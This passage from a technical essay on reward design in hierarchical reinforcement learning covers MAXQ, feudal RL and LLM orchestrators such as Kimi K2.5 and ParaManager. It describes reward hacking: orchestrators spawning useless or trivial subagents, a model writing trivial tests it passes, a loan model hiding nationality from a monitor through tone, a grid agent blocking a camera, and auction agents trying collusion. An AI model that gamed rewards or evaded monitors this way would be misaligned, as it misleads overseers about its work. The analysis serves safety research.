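If both doors have a pseudo-reward of 0, the worker takes door A and the whole task takes 13 steps. This is recursively optimal, because the worker leaves the room as fast as it can and the robot then takes the shortest way from door A to the goal. The task's reward is correct and is higher for the route through B. The robot takes four extra steps because the worker's reward doesn't count the steps after the door.

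Setting each door's pseudo-reward to the value of what follows, −10 at A and −4 at B, fixes this. Only the difference of 6 between the doors matters, but it has to be right for the worker to choose well from every square in the room. A difference of 3 is enough from the starting square, but not from a square one step from A and five from B. The best route from there still goes through B, with a total return of −9 against −11 through A, but the worker's own return would be −2 through B and −1 through A.

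In the ditch example above, a final potential that did not cancel made a bad ending attractive. A pseudo-reward is a similar uncancelled term, but the designer includes it on purpose to make one ending more attractive than another. To choose it correctly, the designer needs to know the values of the later part of the task before training starts, and those values change with the task. If the goal moves so that A is 4 steps from it and B is 10, the worker still goes through B under the old pseudo-rewards, for a total of 15. With no pseudo-reward, it would go through A, for a total of 7.

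Dietterich accepts some loss in exchange for workers that a designer can reuse. A worker that leaves by the nearest door needs no information about where the goal is, so the same worker serves every goal. Leaving out such details also saves memory; without this, MAXQ would have to store 14,000 values for the taxi task, compared with 3,000 for a flat learner (one without a hierarchy). In a navigation task from earlier work by Leslie Kaelbling, MAXQ with such details left out learned about three times as fast as the flat learner. But the flat learner's final policy reached the goal about one step sooner on average, even when MAXQ could reconsider its choice of subtask at every step.

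The manager also has to leave the pseudo-reward out of its own calculations. With a pseudo-reward of −4 at B, the worker's return is −9, although leaving the room takes only 5 steps. A manager that used the −9 and added the 4 steps to the goal would calculate a return of −13, and might choose another plan with a return of −11. MAXQ therefore learns two completion functions for each subtask. The worker uses the one with the pseudo-reward to choose its actions, and the levels above use the one without it.

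### Giving the worker the later values

The designer doesn't have to supply the later values. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin (1995) that starts with guesses for the doors, solves all the subtasks, computes what each door is worth under the resulting policy, and repeats. With guesses of 0, the first round sends the robot through A but gives values of −10 and −4 for the doors, so the second round sends it through B. Dean and Lin proved that their method converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but repeatedly solving the hierarchy isn't always faster than solving the task without one.

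Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, start from a version of the value equation with a third term, for the reward that arrives after the current subtask ends. A worker that includes this term can reach hierarchical optimality, but the term is hard to learn because it covers the whole future and can depend on almost anything in the environment. In their method, the worker learns only how likely each of its choices is to lead to each end state. The manager supplies its own values for those states, and the worker averages them, weighted by these probabilities. If the end state is the same whatever the worker does, the third term adds the same amount to every choice and the worker can ignore it.

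Marthi and colleagues tested this on a six-by-six taxi grid with two passengers who had different fares and destinations. The recursively optimal learner did slightly worse than the two hierarchically optimal ones because it too often took high-paying passengers to remote destinations. Serving a passenger ends at the drop-off, so the time needed to return from a remote place did not count against the choice of passenger.

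A designer can also replace "leave the room" with two subtasks, "leave by A" and "leave by B", and let the manager learn which to call. Each subtask then has a single exit, and the designer doesn't have to know the later values in advance. Dietterich similarly suggests making a few copies of a subtask that differ only in their pseudo-rewards. This adds subtasks to learn, and it stops working once a worker can reach the same door in different conditions. As Marthi and colleagues point out, even driving to a fixed square no longer has a unique end state if the taxi uses fuel, because the route affects how much is left.

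*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps the task's reward in the subtask and values each stopping state at its estimated value for the whole task, plus a bonus for stopping at a chosen feature. With accurate estimates and no bonus, the worker in the example takes door B. With a bonus of more than 4 for stopping at A, it goes to A instead. This produces an option for reaching A, which is useful for planning if A is sometimes worth more than it is now. As in MAXQ, the worker is still penalised for bad steps along the way, whereas a worker rewarded only for arriving would ignore them.

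### Finishing a subtask or reconsidering

Hierarchies can also lose reward because the manager has to wait for a subtask to end. If a random event moves the robot somewhere unexpected, another subtask may now be the better choice. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between the loss caused by waiting while the system runs and the loss caused by having trained the manager to wait. In their grid example, each step gives a reward of −1.

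| Manager trained to | Return if it waits for each subtask to end | Return if it can switch at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | −12 | −11 |
| Switch | −14 | −8 |

Letting the manager switch saves one step, and retraining it for switching saves three more. A manager that learned to rely on switching does worst if it then has to wait. Liu and Jing prove that in a two-level hierarchy, switching never lowers the return of a manager that was optimal under its original rule. Switching can lower the return in deeper hierarchies, because the subtasks in between may have different rewards. Switching would not help the robot in the room with two doors if "leave the room" is the only subtask available there.

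Researchers had often claimed that hierarchical agents learn efficiently only if they commit to finishing their subtasks. In *Reducing Commitment to Tasks with Off-Policy Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Bloch (2011) found that agents without this commitment learned efficiently in a cliff-walking task. In the taxi task, reducing commitment as exploration went on improved both training performance and the final policy.

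### Ending a subtask without doing the work

In the two-door example, the worker completes its subtask by leaving the room. A worker can also meet the end condition without producing the state that the manager needs, in which case it fails at the subtask itself. In both cases, the worker's reward is hackable relative to the reward for the whole task, as Skalse and colleagues define the term.

Dietterich found an example in a maze of hallways and intersections that Ron Parr had designed. One subtask was to leave a hallway. If the subtask ends when the robot enters any intersection, the worker's best policy is to step back into the one it just left, since crossing the hallway takes at least a dozen moves. The robot is then back where it started, but the manager needs it at the far end. An orchestrator that accepts a subagent's claim to have finished runs a similar risk.

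He gives another example with the two-door room. Suppose the robot can also move back from the goal's room into the first room, and the subtask for the goal's room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. The doors are usually nearer than the goal, so the worker goes back to the first room. The manager then calls "leave the room" again, and from most positions the robot goes back and forth forever.

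The designer can fix this by correcting the end condition or specifying which endings count as success. In the maze, Dietterich required the robot to enter a different intersection. More generally, he gives successful endings a pseudo-reward of 0 and all others a large penalty, such as −100. This penalty doesn't help with the two doors, because leaving by either one is a success. Likewise, correct values for doors A and B would not stop a worker from getting credit for success at some third place that the designer forgot to exclude.

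Giving the worker the manager's value for every end state can solve both problems, but only if those values are right. Parr's own method, in which a worker's choices depend on the whole task, did not have to exclude the old intersection, because going back there does not help the robot reach the goal. If the manager uses the same faulty sensor as the end condition, however, it will value a false success as highly as a real one. This would happen with the tomato-watering robot, which can stand where every tomato appears watered.

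A potential-based bonus for progress solves neither problem, because it leaves the best policy for the subtask unchanged.

### Reward hiding in feudal reinforcement learning

Dayan and Hinton (1993), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, went further in separating a worker's reward from the task. They divided a maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and so on, and gave each area a manager. Each manager takes orders from the level above and can order a move to a neighbouring area or a search for the goal within the current one. Only the lowest level moves the agent.

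Their first principle, reward hiding, is that a manager rewards a worker for carrying out an order whether or not the order was good. Suppose the manager in the two-door example orders "leave by A". The worker goes to A and receives its full reward, although the whole task costs 13. The manager bears that cost and can learn to order B next time. If the worker goes to B instead, it receives nothing, even though B is better for the task.

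The second principle is information hiding. A worker receives its manager's order but not the order the manager received from above. The manager observes the agent's position only at the scale of its own choices, and not how the worker got there. It must still observe whether the worker carried out the order and what penalty the worker incurred in doing so.

Reward hiding makes the worker's problem easier because its reward comes soon after the order and does not depend on whether the manager chose well. A worker can become good at reaching door A before the robot has ever reached the goal. If the worker were also penalised for the cost of 13, it might learn to avoid A, and would then have to unlearn this if the goal moved close to A.

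In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first, because many of its moves did not carry out the orders from above. Later it learned the way to the goal much faster. The pattern was similar after the goal was moved, since the workers already knew how to get around the maze. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either method, so they advise caution in interpreting the comparison. Feudal training can also be wasteful, because workers must learn to carry out every order they might receive, including useless ones.

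Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to teams. Teams whose workers earned rewards for reaching a manager's subgoals did substantially better than teams with a shared reward, especially as the teams grew. This advantage depended on the manager having an adequate set of subgoals to choose from.

The manager must also not mark down an order because a worker failed to carry it out. In the feudal maze, managers learned only from moves on which the levels below had obeyed. In Bloch's example, the manager chooses between an action worth 10 and a subtask in which the worker picks an action worth 1 or one worth 100. The worker usually picks the better one but sometimes explores the other. Without a rule like the one in the feudal maze, a manager that judged the subtask by its latest result preferred the action worth 10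 half of the time. Bloch's remedy is to skip the manager's update whenever the worker is exploring.

Under reward hiding, the worker's reward also leaves out any side effect not specified in the order. Suppose two routes lead to door B, a 5-step route over gravel and a 6-step paved one. The gravel punctures a tyre, which adds a penalty of 10 later. A worker rewarded for reaching B quickly takes the gravel, and the total penalty for the whole task is 5 + 4 + 10 = 19, compared with 10 by the paved route. The manager observes only that ordering B leads to a penalty of 19 and ordering A to one of 13, so it learns to order A, and the robot never uses the best route.

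Marthi and colleagues conclude that a worker needs the later values only of variables that it affects and that matter to its manager. The tyre's condition is such a variable. The designer can penalise the worker for punctures, or the manager can value arriving at B with a flat tyre at −14 and with a sound one at −4. Either change makes the worker choose the paved route. If the reward for the whole task also does not account for punctures, the manager's values will not reflect them, and the worker will keep taking the gravel route.

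## Rewards for delegating work

A manager trained on the reward for the whole task may learn never to use its workers. Designers therefore sometimes add a term to the manager's reward for delegating. This term is a proxy too, because delegating is useful only if it improves the result or produces it sooner.

The problem is older than language models. In 2017, Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup introduced option-critic, which learns options and their termination conditions from the task's reward, without subgoals from a designer. The options tended to degenerate. Either one option did the whole task, or the options shrank until each lasted a single step, so that the manager in effect chose every action. Liu and Jing proved that in two-level hierarchies, being free to switch options never lowers an optimal manager's return. The task's reward therefore does not favour longer options.

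In 2018, Harb, Bacon and colleagues added a deliberation cost, a penalty applied each time an option ends and the manager has to choose again. Suppose continuing is worth 9.95 and the best alternative is worth 10. Without a penalty, it is better to end the option. With a penalty of 0.1, the alternative is worth only 9.9, so the option continues. With a penalty of 2, the alternative is worth only 8, so the manager would keep even an option worth 8.5. The penalty is right only if it matches the resources a decision uses, such as computing time.

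### The reward for Kimi K2.5's orchestrator

In language-model systems, the manager is an orchestrator, a model that splits a task into subtasks and starts another model, a subagent, for each one. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how Moonshot AI trained such an orchestrator. Its subagents work at the same time, each with its own instructions and working memory, and return only their results. According to the model's launch post, one task can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls.

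Only the orchestrator learns during this training. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, small ones at first and larger ones later. One reason for freezing them is credit assignment. You can't tell from the final answer which subagents worked well, so rewarding them all for it would reinforce some mistakes and discourage some good work. The other reason is stability, since an orchestrator has difficulty learning to direct subagents that keep changing. Freezing also leaves the orchestrator as the only part of the system that can learn to exploit a reward, but it prevents the subagents from getting better at their own work.

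The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf.

The first term, r_parallel, is a reward for starting subagents, and r_finish is the rate at which subagents finish their subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much these two terms count. The last term, r_perf, measures whether the system solved the task and how well.

r_parallel is meant to prevent what the Kimi Team call serial collapse, in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything alone. Training compares several attempts at the same problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose an orchestrator solves 60 per cent of problems alone but only 40 per cent when it delegates, because it still writes poor instructions. With practice, it would solve 70 per cent by delegating. But training makes it delegate less often, so it gets less of that practice. Once every attempt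 runs alone, training has no information about the rewards from delegating.

In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) argues that no reward for completed runs can show whether a subagent was needed, because the run without it never took place. Comparing other attempts at the same problem gives an approximate answer, but only while some attempts delegate and others do not.

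A reward for starting subagents gives the orchestrator an incentive to start useless ones. The Kimi Team call this spurious parallelism and describe it as "a reward-hacking behavior". They added the reward r_finish to prevent it, reasoning that an orchestrator cannot collect r_finish by starting many subagents on tasks they cannot complete.

### Gaming the finish rate

The orchestrator writes the subtasks, so it can also raise r_finish by making them trivial. For example, it might ask ten subagents to look up today's date and then do the actual task alone. In the invented example below, r_parallel is the number of subagents divided by ten, r_finish is the fraction of subagents that finish, and both weights are 0.5. The numbers are average rewards.

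| Plan | r_perf alone | With r_parallel | With both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Four useful subtasks, three finished | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.28 |
| Ten vague subtasks, two finished | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Ten trivial subtasks, all finished | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.60 |

With r_parallel alone, the orchestrator gets more reward for the vague subtasks than for the useful ones. Adding r_finish reverses that order, but the trivial subtasks get the most reward in either case. Completion shows only that a subtask was feasible, and trivial subtasks are the most feasible. The Kimi Team, however, write that rewarding completed subtasks guides the orchestrator towards valid and effective ways of dividing the work.

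A manager that is rewarded when its workers succeed gains from giving easy orders. Dayan and Hinton's feudal managers did not have this incentive, because they received no reward merely for having their orders carried out.

How easy r_finish is to exploit also depends on what counts as finishing. *Kimi K2.5* describes it as successful completion of the assigned subtask, whereas Zhang describes it as a reward for all subagents reaching termination. Under Zhang's description, a subagent that gives up and returns nothing would also count as finished. The two also differ on r_parallel. Zhang describes it as a reward for speedup over a serial run, but *Kimi K2.5* calls it an instantiation reward, meaning a reward for starting subagents. If the reward were for speedup, starting useless subagents would receive no reward.

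One possible fix is to give the extra rewards only when the final answer is correct. Zhang reports that two other systems, MATPO and Agent Lightning, do this with rewards for tool calls to discourage redundant calls. In the example, this would narrow the gap but not close it, because the trivial subtasks would still earn 0.6 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.20 and the useful ones 0.7 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.375) = 1.10.

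### Removing the extra terms during training

The Kimi Team instead reduce both weights to zero during training. By the end, only r_perf counts, and creating useful subtasks is the best plan in the table.

This protects the final objective, but the orchestrator still has to find the best plan. If it has learned to start ten trivial subagents, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time, as often as when it works alone. Since r_perf as the Kimi Team describe it does not penalise the use of subagents, it gives the orchestrator no reason to stop starting them. If the weights fall too early, an orchestrator that has not yet learned to delegate well may also go back to working alone. Zhang lists this return to serial collapse among the known failures of such training.

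A bonus built from a potential function leaves the best policy unchanged throughout training, but it could not have prevented serial collapse here. The training algorithm gives each attempt a single reward and subtracts the average over all attempts at the same problem. Without discounting, and with a final potential of zero, this bonus adds the same total to every attempt, so the subtraction would remove it. A bonus can encourage delegation under this algorithm only if it favours some attempts over others, which also allows an orchestrator to exploit it.

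As Zhang notes, Moonshot has not disclosed the schedule for the weights, or enough about the training data and ablations (runs that leave out one component at a time) for others to reproduce the method. The schedule would help readers interpret the published training curves, in which accuracy and parallelism rise together. If parallelism kept rising after the weights reached zero, the task's own reward must have supported it. If it rose only while r_parallel still had a nonzero weight, the bonus may have caused the rise.

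In the published results, a single agent scored 60.6 per cent on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, and the trained swarm scored 78.4. A single agent that discarded its history whenever its memory filled up scored 74.9, so most of the swarm's advantage may come from giving each subagent a fresh memory. On WideSearch, a test of compiling large tables of facts from the web, the single agent scored 72.7 and the swarm 79.0. On Moonshot's own set of tasks suited to parallel work, the single agent scored 41.6 and the swarm 58.3. These results support using subagents, but they do not separate the effects of r_parallel and r_finish from those of the rest of the training.

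### Counting critical steps

The Kimi Team also encourage useful parallelism through the limit on how long a run may take. They divide a run into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator acts, usually for one step, and may start a group of subagents. The length of the run in critical steps is

CriticalSteps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t),

where S_main,t is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t and S_sub,i,t is the number taken by subagent i. Only the slowest subagent in each stage counts.

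Suppose a task needs 30 steps of searching. An orchestrator that delegates also spends one step starting the subagents and one writing the answer.

| Plan | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 30 | 30 |
| Three subagents with 10 steps each | 32 | 12 |
| Three subagents with 24, 3 and 3 steps | 32 | 26 |
| Three subagents with 10 steps each, and seven more that repeat their work | 102 | 12 |

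If a run may take at most 20 critical steps, the orchestrator fails when it works alone or divides the work badly. Success at the task then depends on dividing the work well, and this incentive remains after the weights of the other reward terms reach zero. The Kimi Team strengthened this incentive with synthetic training tasks that are difficult to complete one step at a time within the limits, such as searching many independent sources. The prompts do not tell the model to work in parallel.

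However, the measure does little to penalise waste. The Kimi Team point out that extra subtasks bring little benefit unless they shorten the slowest branch. But they can also carry little or no penalty. The last plan in the table uses more than three times as many total steps as the second but has the same number of critical steps. Ten trivial one-step subtasks would add only two critical steps to a run, one to start them and one to carry them out. A designer who wants to limit computing costs as well as waiting time would have to penalise total steps too.

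### Parallelism as a proxy for speed

In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether orchestrators that run more subagents at once also save more time. They tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. The tasks include downloading files, finding the causes of software failures and writing long surveys. The orchestrator is not allowed to use tools or answer by itself, so it has to delegate to subagents, which it chooses from six smaller models.

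The parallelism rate is the average number of subagents running at once, over the time when at least one is running. The parallelism gain is the total time spent on all model and tool calls, divided by the time the whole run took:

gain = (T_model + T_tool) / T_wall.

Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate, but its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a slightly lower rate. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with a moderate rate. Gao and colleagues conclude that the number of subagents running at once matters less than how the orchestrator organises them, such as whether some have to wait for others.

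A high rate did not go with a high score either. Kimi K2.5 averaged 32.8 over the eight tasks, ninth of the ten models, while GPT-5.4 came first with 50.5. Qwen3.5-397B, which had one of the two highest rates, came third with 40.6. The test did not include a version of Kimi K2.5 trained without its reward for starting subagents, so it cannot show whether that reward lowered the score. The conditions also differed greatly from those of Moonshot's tests. On tasks from WideSearch, Kimi K2.5 scored 12 in SwarmBench, where it had to direct smaller models from other companies, and 79 in Moonshot's tests, where it directed its own subagents.

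The parallelism gain measures speed better than the rate does, but it is also flawed. Suppose one subagent needs 12 minutes for a task.

| Plan | Actual time (minutes) | Rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subagent does everything | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Four subagents do a quarter each | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Four subagents do a quarter each, and the orchestrator plans and merges for nine minutes | 12 | 4 | 1.75 |
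| Four subagents each do everything | 12 | 4 | 4 |

The gain correctly gives a lower value to the plan with the slow orchestrator, which the rate does not. But it gives four copies of the whole task the same value as a proper division, although the copies save no time. The formula treats all the work as necessary, so running the copies in parallel counts as saving the time they would take in sequence. An orchestrator trained to raise the gain could therefore raise it by using redundant subagents. The copies might still be useful as a check on each other, but that would show up in the accuracy. A safer measure of speed is the time an orchestrator takes to reach a given score, compared with the time a single agent takes. The Kimi Team use this measure on WideSearch, where the swarm was 3 to 4.5 times as fast.

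Rewarding delegation also makes sense only if delegation helps. Gao and colleagues tested this on four of the tasks by giving a single agent the same budget as a swarm, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both the single agent and the orchestrator. The swarm did better on three of them. For example, it scored 40.5 on writing long surveys, compared with 31.3 for the single agent with the same budget and 26.2 for one with the usual budget. It did no better at finding the causes of software failures, where a reward for starting subagents would encourage the orchestrator to use more of them without improving the results. On the other three tasks, part of the swarm's advantage may come from the other models in its pool.

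### ParaManager's thresholds and budgets

*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) limits the reward for delegation in a different way. Its orchestrator, ParaManager, has 4 billion parameters and directs three larger models, along with tools such as a Python interpreter. ParaManager can make up to four calls at once in each round, for up to 12 rounds. Its reward is the sum of four terms, each between 0 and 1.

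| Term | Condition for the full reward |
|---|---|
| Task | The final answer is correct |
| Format | Every round follows the required template |
| Diversity | Half for at least 1.25 calls per round on average, half for at least three different tools |
| Efficiency | Half for at most 12,288 tokens, half for at most 8 units of tool cost |

Each half of the efficiency term falls steadily once the run exceeds its budget and reaches zero at twice the budget. The parallelism condition is easy to meet, since five calls in four rounds are enough. Further calls add no reward, and a run that makes too many loses part of the efficiency term. ParaManager's reward therefore gives it little incentive to start subagents without limit, even though the reward for parallelism does not fall to zero during training.

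The fixed weights cause a different problem, because a correct answer is worth only one point out of four. A wrong answer that meets all the other conditions earns 3, while a correct answer reached with one tool and one call per round, using 1.5 times both budgets, earns 1 + 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.5. In most cases, ParaManager can meet the other conditions and still try to answer correctly. The terms conflict only when an extra call or a shorter run reduces accuracy.

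The training algorithm can make such conflicts worse. It samples eight attempts at each question, subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If seven attempts earn the same reward and the eighth earns less, the eighth gets a score of about −2.6 however small the difference is. If all eight attempts are correct but one narrowly misses the parallelism condition, that one therefore gets the same score as a single wrong answer among seven correct ones. Yuan and colleagues kept only questions that a larger model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which makes groups of eight correct attempts less common, at least early in training.

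ParaManager also shows that a reward for parallelism may not be enough to prevent serial collapse. When Yuan and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the untrained model, it stopped using tools and answered directly. Early on, it rarely wrote executable tool calls, so it had little chance to earn reward for them. They solved this by first training the model on 4,470 successful runs of a larger model, favouring runs that had recovered from failed calls.

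The finished ParaManager averaged 70.5 per cent on eight sets of maths, science, general-knowledge and programming questions, compared with 66.5 per cent for a version restricted to one call at a time. On the maths questions, working in parallel took 529 seconds instead of 660 but used about 18 per cent more tokens. This comparison supports parallel work, but it does not show the effect of rewarding it, because the restricted version could not work in parallel.

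Yuan and colleagues also found that ParaManager spread its calls more evenly over the tools after training, which they attribute to the needs of the subtasks. A simpler possible explanation is that the reward gives credit for using three tools, and that they had selected the demonstrations so that no single tool dominated.

Zhang, whose survey covers ParaManager, found no method that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop. ParaManager comes close, because it ends a run by choosing a "final answer" action and the efficiency term lowers its reward if it continues for too long.

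### Whether each added term is another exploit

Zhang suggests that every term added to a reward gives the system one more thing to exploit. If a reward combines the task's outcome with scores for reasoning steps, tool calls and a judge's opinion, the system can raise it in four ways, and only the outcome score depends on the truth. The survey lists typical exploits, such as redundant calls when tool calls are rewarded, longer messages when messages are rewarded, and useless subagents when parallelism is rewarded.

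As evidence, Zhang observes that two methods with many reward terms, MALT and SHARP, typically report smaller gains over their own baselines than two with few terms, Dr. MAS and Puppeteer. Zhang calls this a hypothesis, not an established law, because the methods cannot be compared directly. Differences between the baselines alone could explain the pattern. For example, Dr. MAS addresses the instability of a standard algorithm when that algorithm trains several agents, so a large gain over it may reflect a weak baseline. A small gain is also poor evidence of hacking, since a reward term can be useless without being exploited.

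The one comparison with shared tools and models, however, favours ParaManager, whose reward has four terms. Yuan and colleagues ran Puppeteer with ParaManager's tools and models, and it averaged 65.3 per cent, about five points less than ParaManager. This is not a controlled test of the reward either, because ParaManager was trained with these tools and models, while Puppeteer kept the weights from its original training and can make only one call at a time.

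The number of terms in a reward is probably a poor guide to how easily it can be exploited. In the example with trivial subtasks, r_finish made useful subtasks more attractive than vague ones but trivial subtasks more attractive than either, so a single term removed one exploit and strengthened another. ParaManager's efficiency term limits what the orchestrator can gain from extra calls. Zhang also claims that the orchestrator will later exploit any reward that succeeds in encouraging delegation early in training. That is likely if the reward grows with every subagent, but much less likely if it stops growing at a low threshold, as ParaManager's does.

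## Whether dividing a task limits reward hacking

Dividing a task arguably makes reward hacking less likely, although it can also create new ways to score without doing the work. A short subtask is easier to specify and inspect than a whole task. A worker that earns nothing for what happens after its subtask has no incentive to prepare an exploit for later, so hacks that span several subtasks should become rare. Any remaining hacks would fit within one subtask, where an overseer (the person or program that judges the work) has a better chance of noticing them.

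In the corridor example, a bonus for each step towards the goal made stepping back and forth more rewarding than finishing. But a step back brings no immediate reward and is useful only because it allows another step forward. An agent that maximised only the reward for its next step would therefore never step back, and would walk to the goal.

The same change would not help on the ramp. At every moment there, waiting gives a higher average speed than merging, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would also wait.

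### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method on this argument. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary training looks for the action a in state s that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards.

MONA replaces the second term with the overseer's approval, r_A:

r(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

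The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can listen to the agent's explanation, consult experts or spend weeks on research, but the approval must not depend on what happened after the action. A MONA agent can therefore learn long plans, but only those whose steps seem useful to the overseer in advance.

Approval resembles a potential-based bonus, since both can reflect how promising a state is. The bonus cancels over a whole run, so it doesn't change the best policy. Approval can change the best policy, because a MONA agent never counts the later loss that would cancel the approval. Approval can therefore correct a flawed reward, but bad approval can also spoil a correct one. If the approval equals the next state's value under the best policy for r, the agent learns that policy. If the value is instead taken under an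 expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, because neither affects the quantity it maximises when choosing its current action. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about that action. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah consider this an improvement because they assume that single actions are easier to evaluate than long plans, since one action offers fewer ways to tamper with the evaluation. They also assume that hacks within one step are usually less dangerous than multi-step hacks, because the designer can keep the steps small. They argue for both assumptions but do not test them.

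### Three test environments

In two of the three environments, a language model worked in two steps. Both training methods used the same rewards in these environments and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also trained the first.

In one of these tasks, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. It earns reward for writing valid and correct tests, but not for covering the problem well, and for writing a program that passes them. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting, it tested a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Such programs passed the model's own tests but did badly on tests the researchers had held back. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the held-back ones.

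The MONA model's reward did not favour good coverage either. Its varied tests presumably came from behaviour it had before training, which ordinary training removed but MONA did not. A model without that behaviour might have written poor tests under both methods.

In the other language task, the model summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. It is supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any mention of it in the summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while comparing income with expenses predicts it 70 per cent of the time. A decision earns 1 if it matches the data and −1 if not, so the highest average reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

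Ordinary training produced scores well above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. English applicants were rejected in this data, and the model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when the applicant was Welsh. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them, and ordinary training still produced the hidden signal. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, so the monitor may not have been the reason it hid the information.

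The third environment is a grid where an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. The run ends when a camera detects a box going in. Each box pushed in adds 1 to the reward, and each move subtracts 0.01. If the agent pushes in one box in 5 moves, its reward is 0.95. If it first blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both in, using 15 moves in total, its reward is 1.85. Agents that optimised over many moves learned to block the camera, but agents that optimised over one move did not.

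*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, for the neural-network agents, ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5 per cent of runs and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent, compared with 0 and 99.9 per cent for MONA. Heath took these figures from data the original researchers had released, so they are not an independent replication. MONA also removed the hack from an agent that was already blocking the camera every time when training began, so it does more than keep an agent from discovering the exploit.

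The approval in this environment was unusually good because Farquhar and colleagues computed it from a policy that was optimal for the true reward, which penalises the second box. When they added noise to the approval, the agent had to optimise over more moves to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, the agent could perform well without hacking if it optimised over the right number of moves, but a designer would have to find that number without knowing how many moves the hack takes.

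### Approval that depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a seemingly sensible way to automate approval in the loan task. They had a frozen model decide on the loan from each summary and used the reward for that decision as the approval. Training was still short-sighted, but the model being trained again learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. The frozen model responded to the tone, so summaries with the right tone earned more approval.

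This matters for hierarchies because a manager usually learns the value of a subtask's end states from later results. In the two-door example, giving the worker those values corrected its choice of door. But if the reward for the whole task is flawed, the learned values will be too. In the programming task, trivial tests would have a high value because they lead to a high reward, so the test writer would again have a reason to write them. Ignoring later results protects against some exploits but also causes the loss at the doors, so a designer who fixes that loss by restoring the learned values gives up the protection.

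The alternative is to rely on the overseer's forecasts, which means giving up good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise. For example, Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because they expected developers to be able to detect and fix those systems' hacks.

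In practice, approval would often come from a trained model. Heath tested this in the camera environment with two small classifiers, one estimating the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking. Approval was the difference between the two estimates. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. These runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the lack of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

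A commenter on the blog post objected that agents would learn actions that look good to the judges but accomplish nothing. One reply was that an overseer who wrongly approves a click will see the mistake in the history and approve going back, so the agent would be inefficient but not useless. This is a good answer for careless mistakes but not for systematic ones. For example, the process reward model in Cheng and colleagues' experiments scored planning steps higher than calculations. A short-sighted learner would keep planning as long as each planning step scored higher than attempting the solution.

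Farquhar and colleagues found no evidence for or against MONA in a setting with several agents. Two agents bid in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed to have the higher limit in half of them. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. During ordinary training, the agents tried such deals, sometimes by hiding their limits in their opening bids. But they eventually settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

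### Separate rewards for choosing and doing

The claim that subtasks are easier to specify has some support of its own. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) uses one reward for the manager's choice of subtask and another for how the worker carries it out. The manager's reward can depend on the previous subtask and the worker's on the current one, whereas a flat reward depends only on the state and the action.

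In one simulation, a household robot moves apples and eggs from a table to a sink. The user wants it to alternate between apples and eggs, and to keep away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg. A flat reward cannot express these preferences because the state does not record what the robot last delivered or what it is on its way to fetch, but it could if the designer added that information to the state. The advantage therefore comes from knowing the subtask, and splitting the reward is one way to use that knowledge.

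Qian and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write 24 reward functions of each kind for each of three simulations, and added them to the existing rewards for the task and its subtasks. The table gives the percentage of policies that reached the highest possible combined score for the task and the preferences. For the two kinds of reward that GPT-4o wrote, it includes only policies that completed the task.

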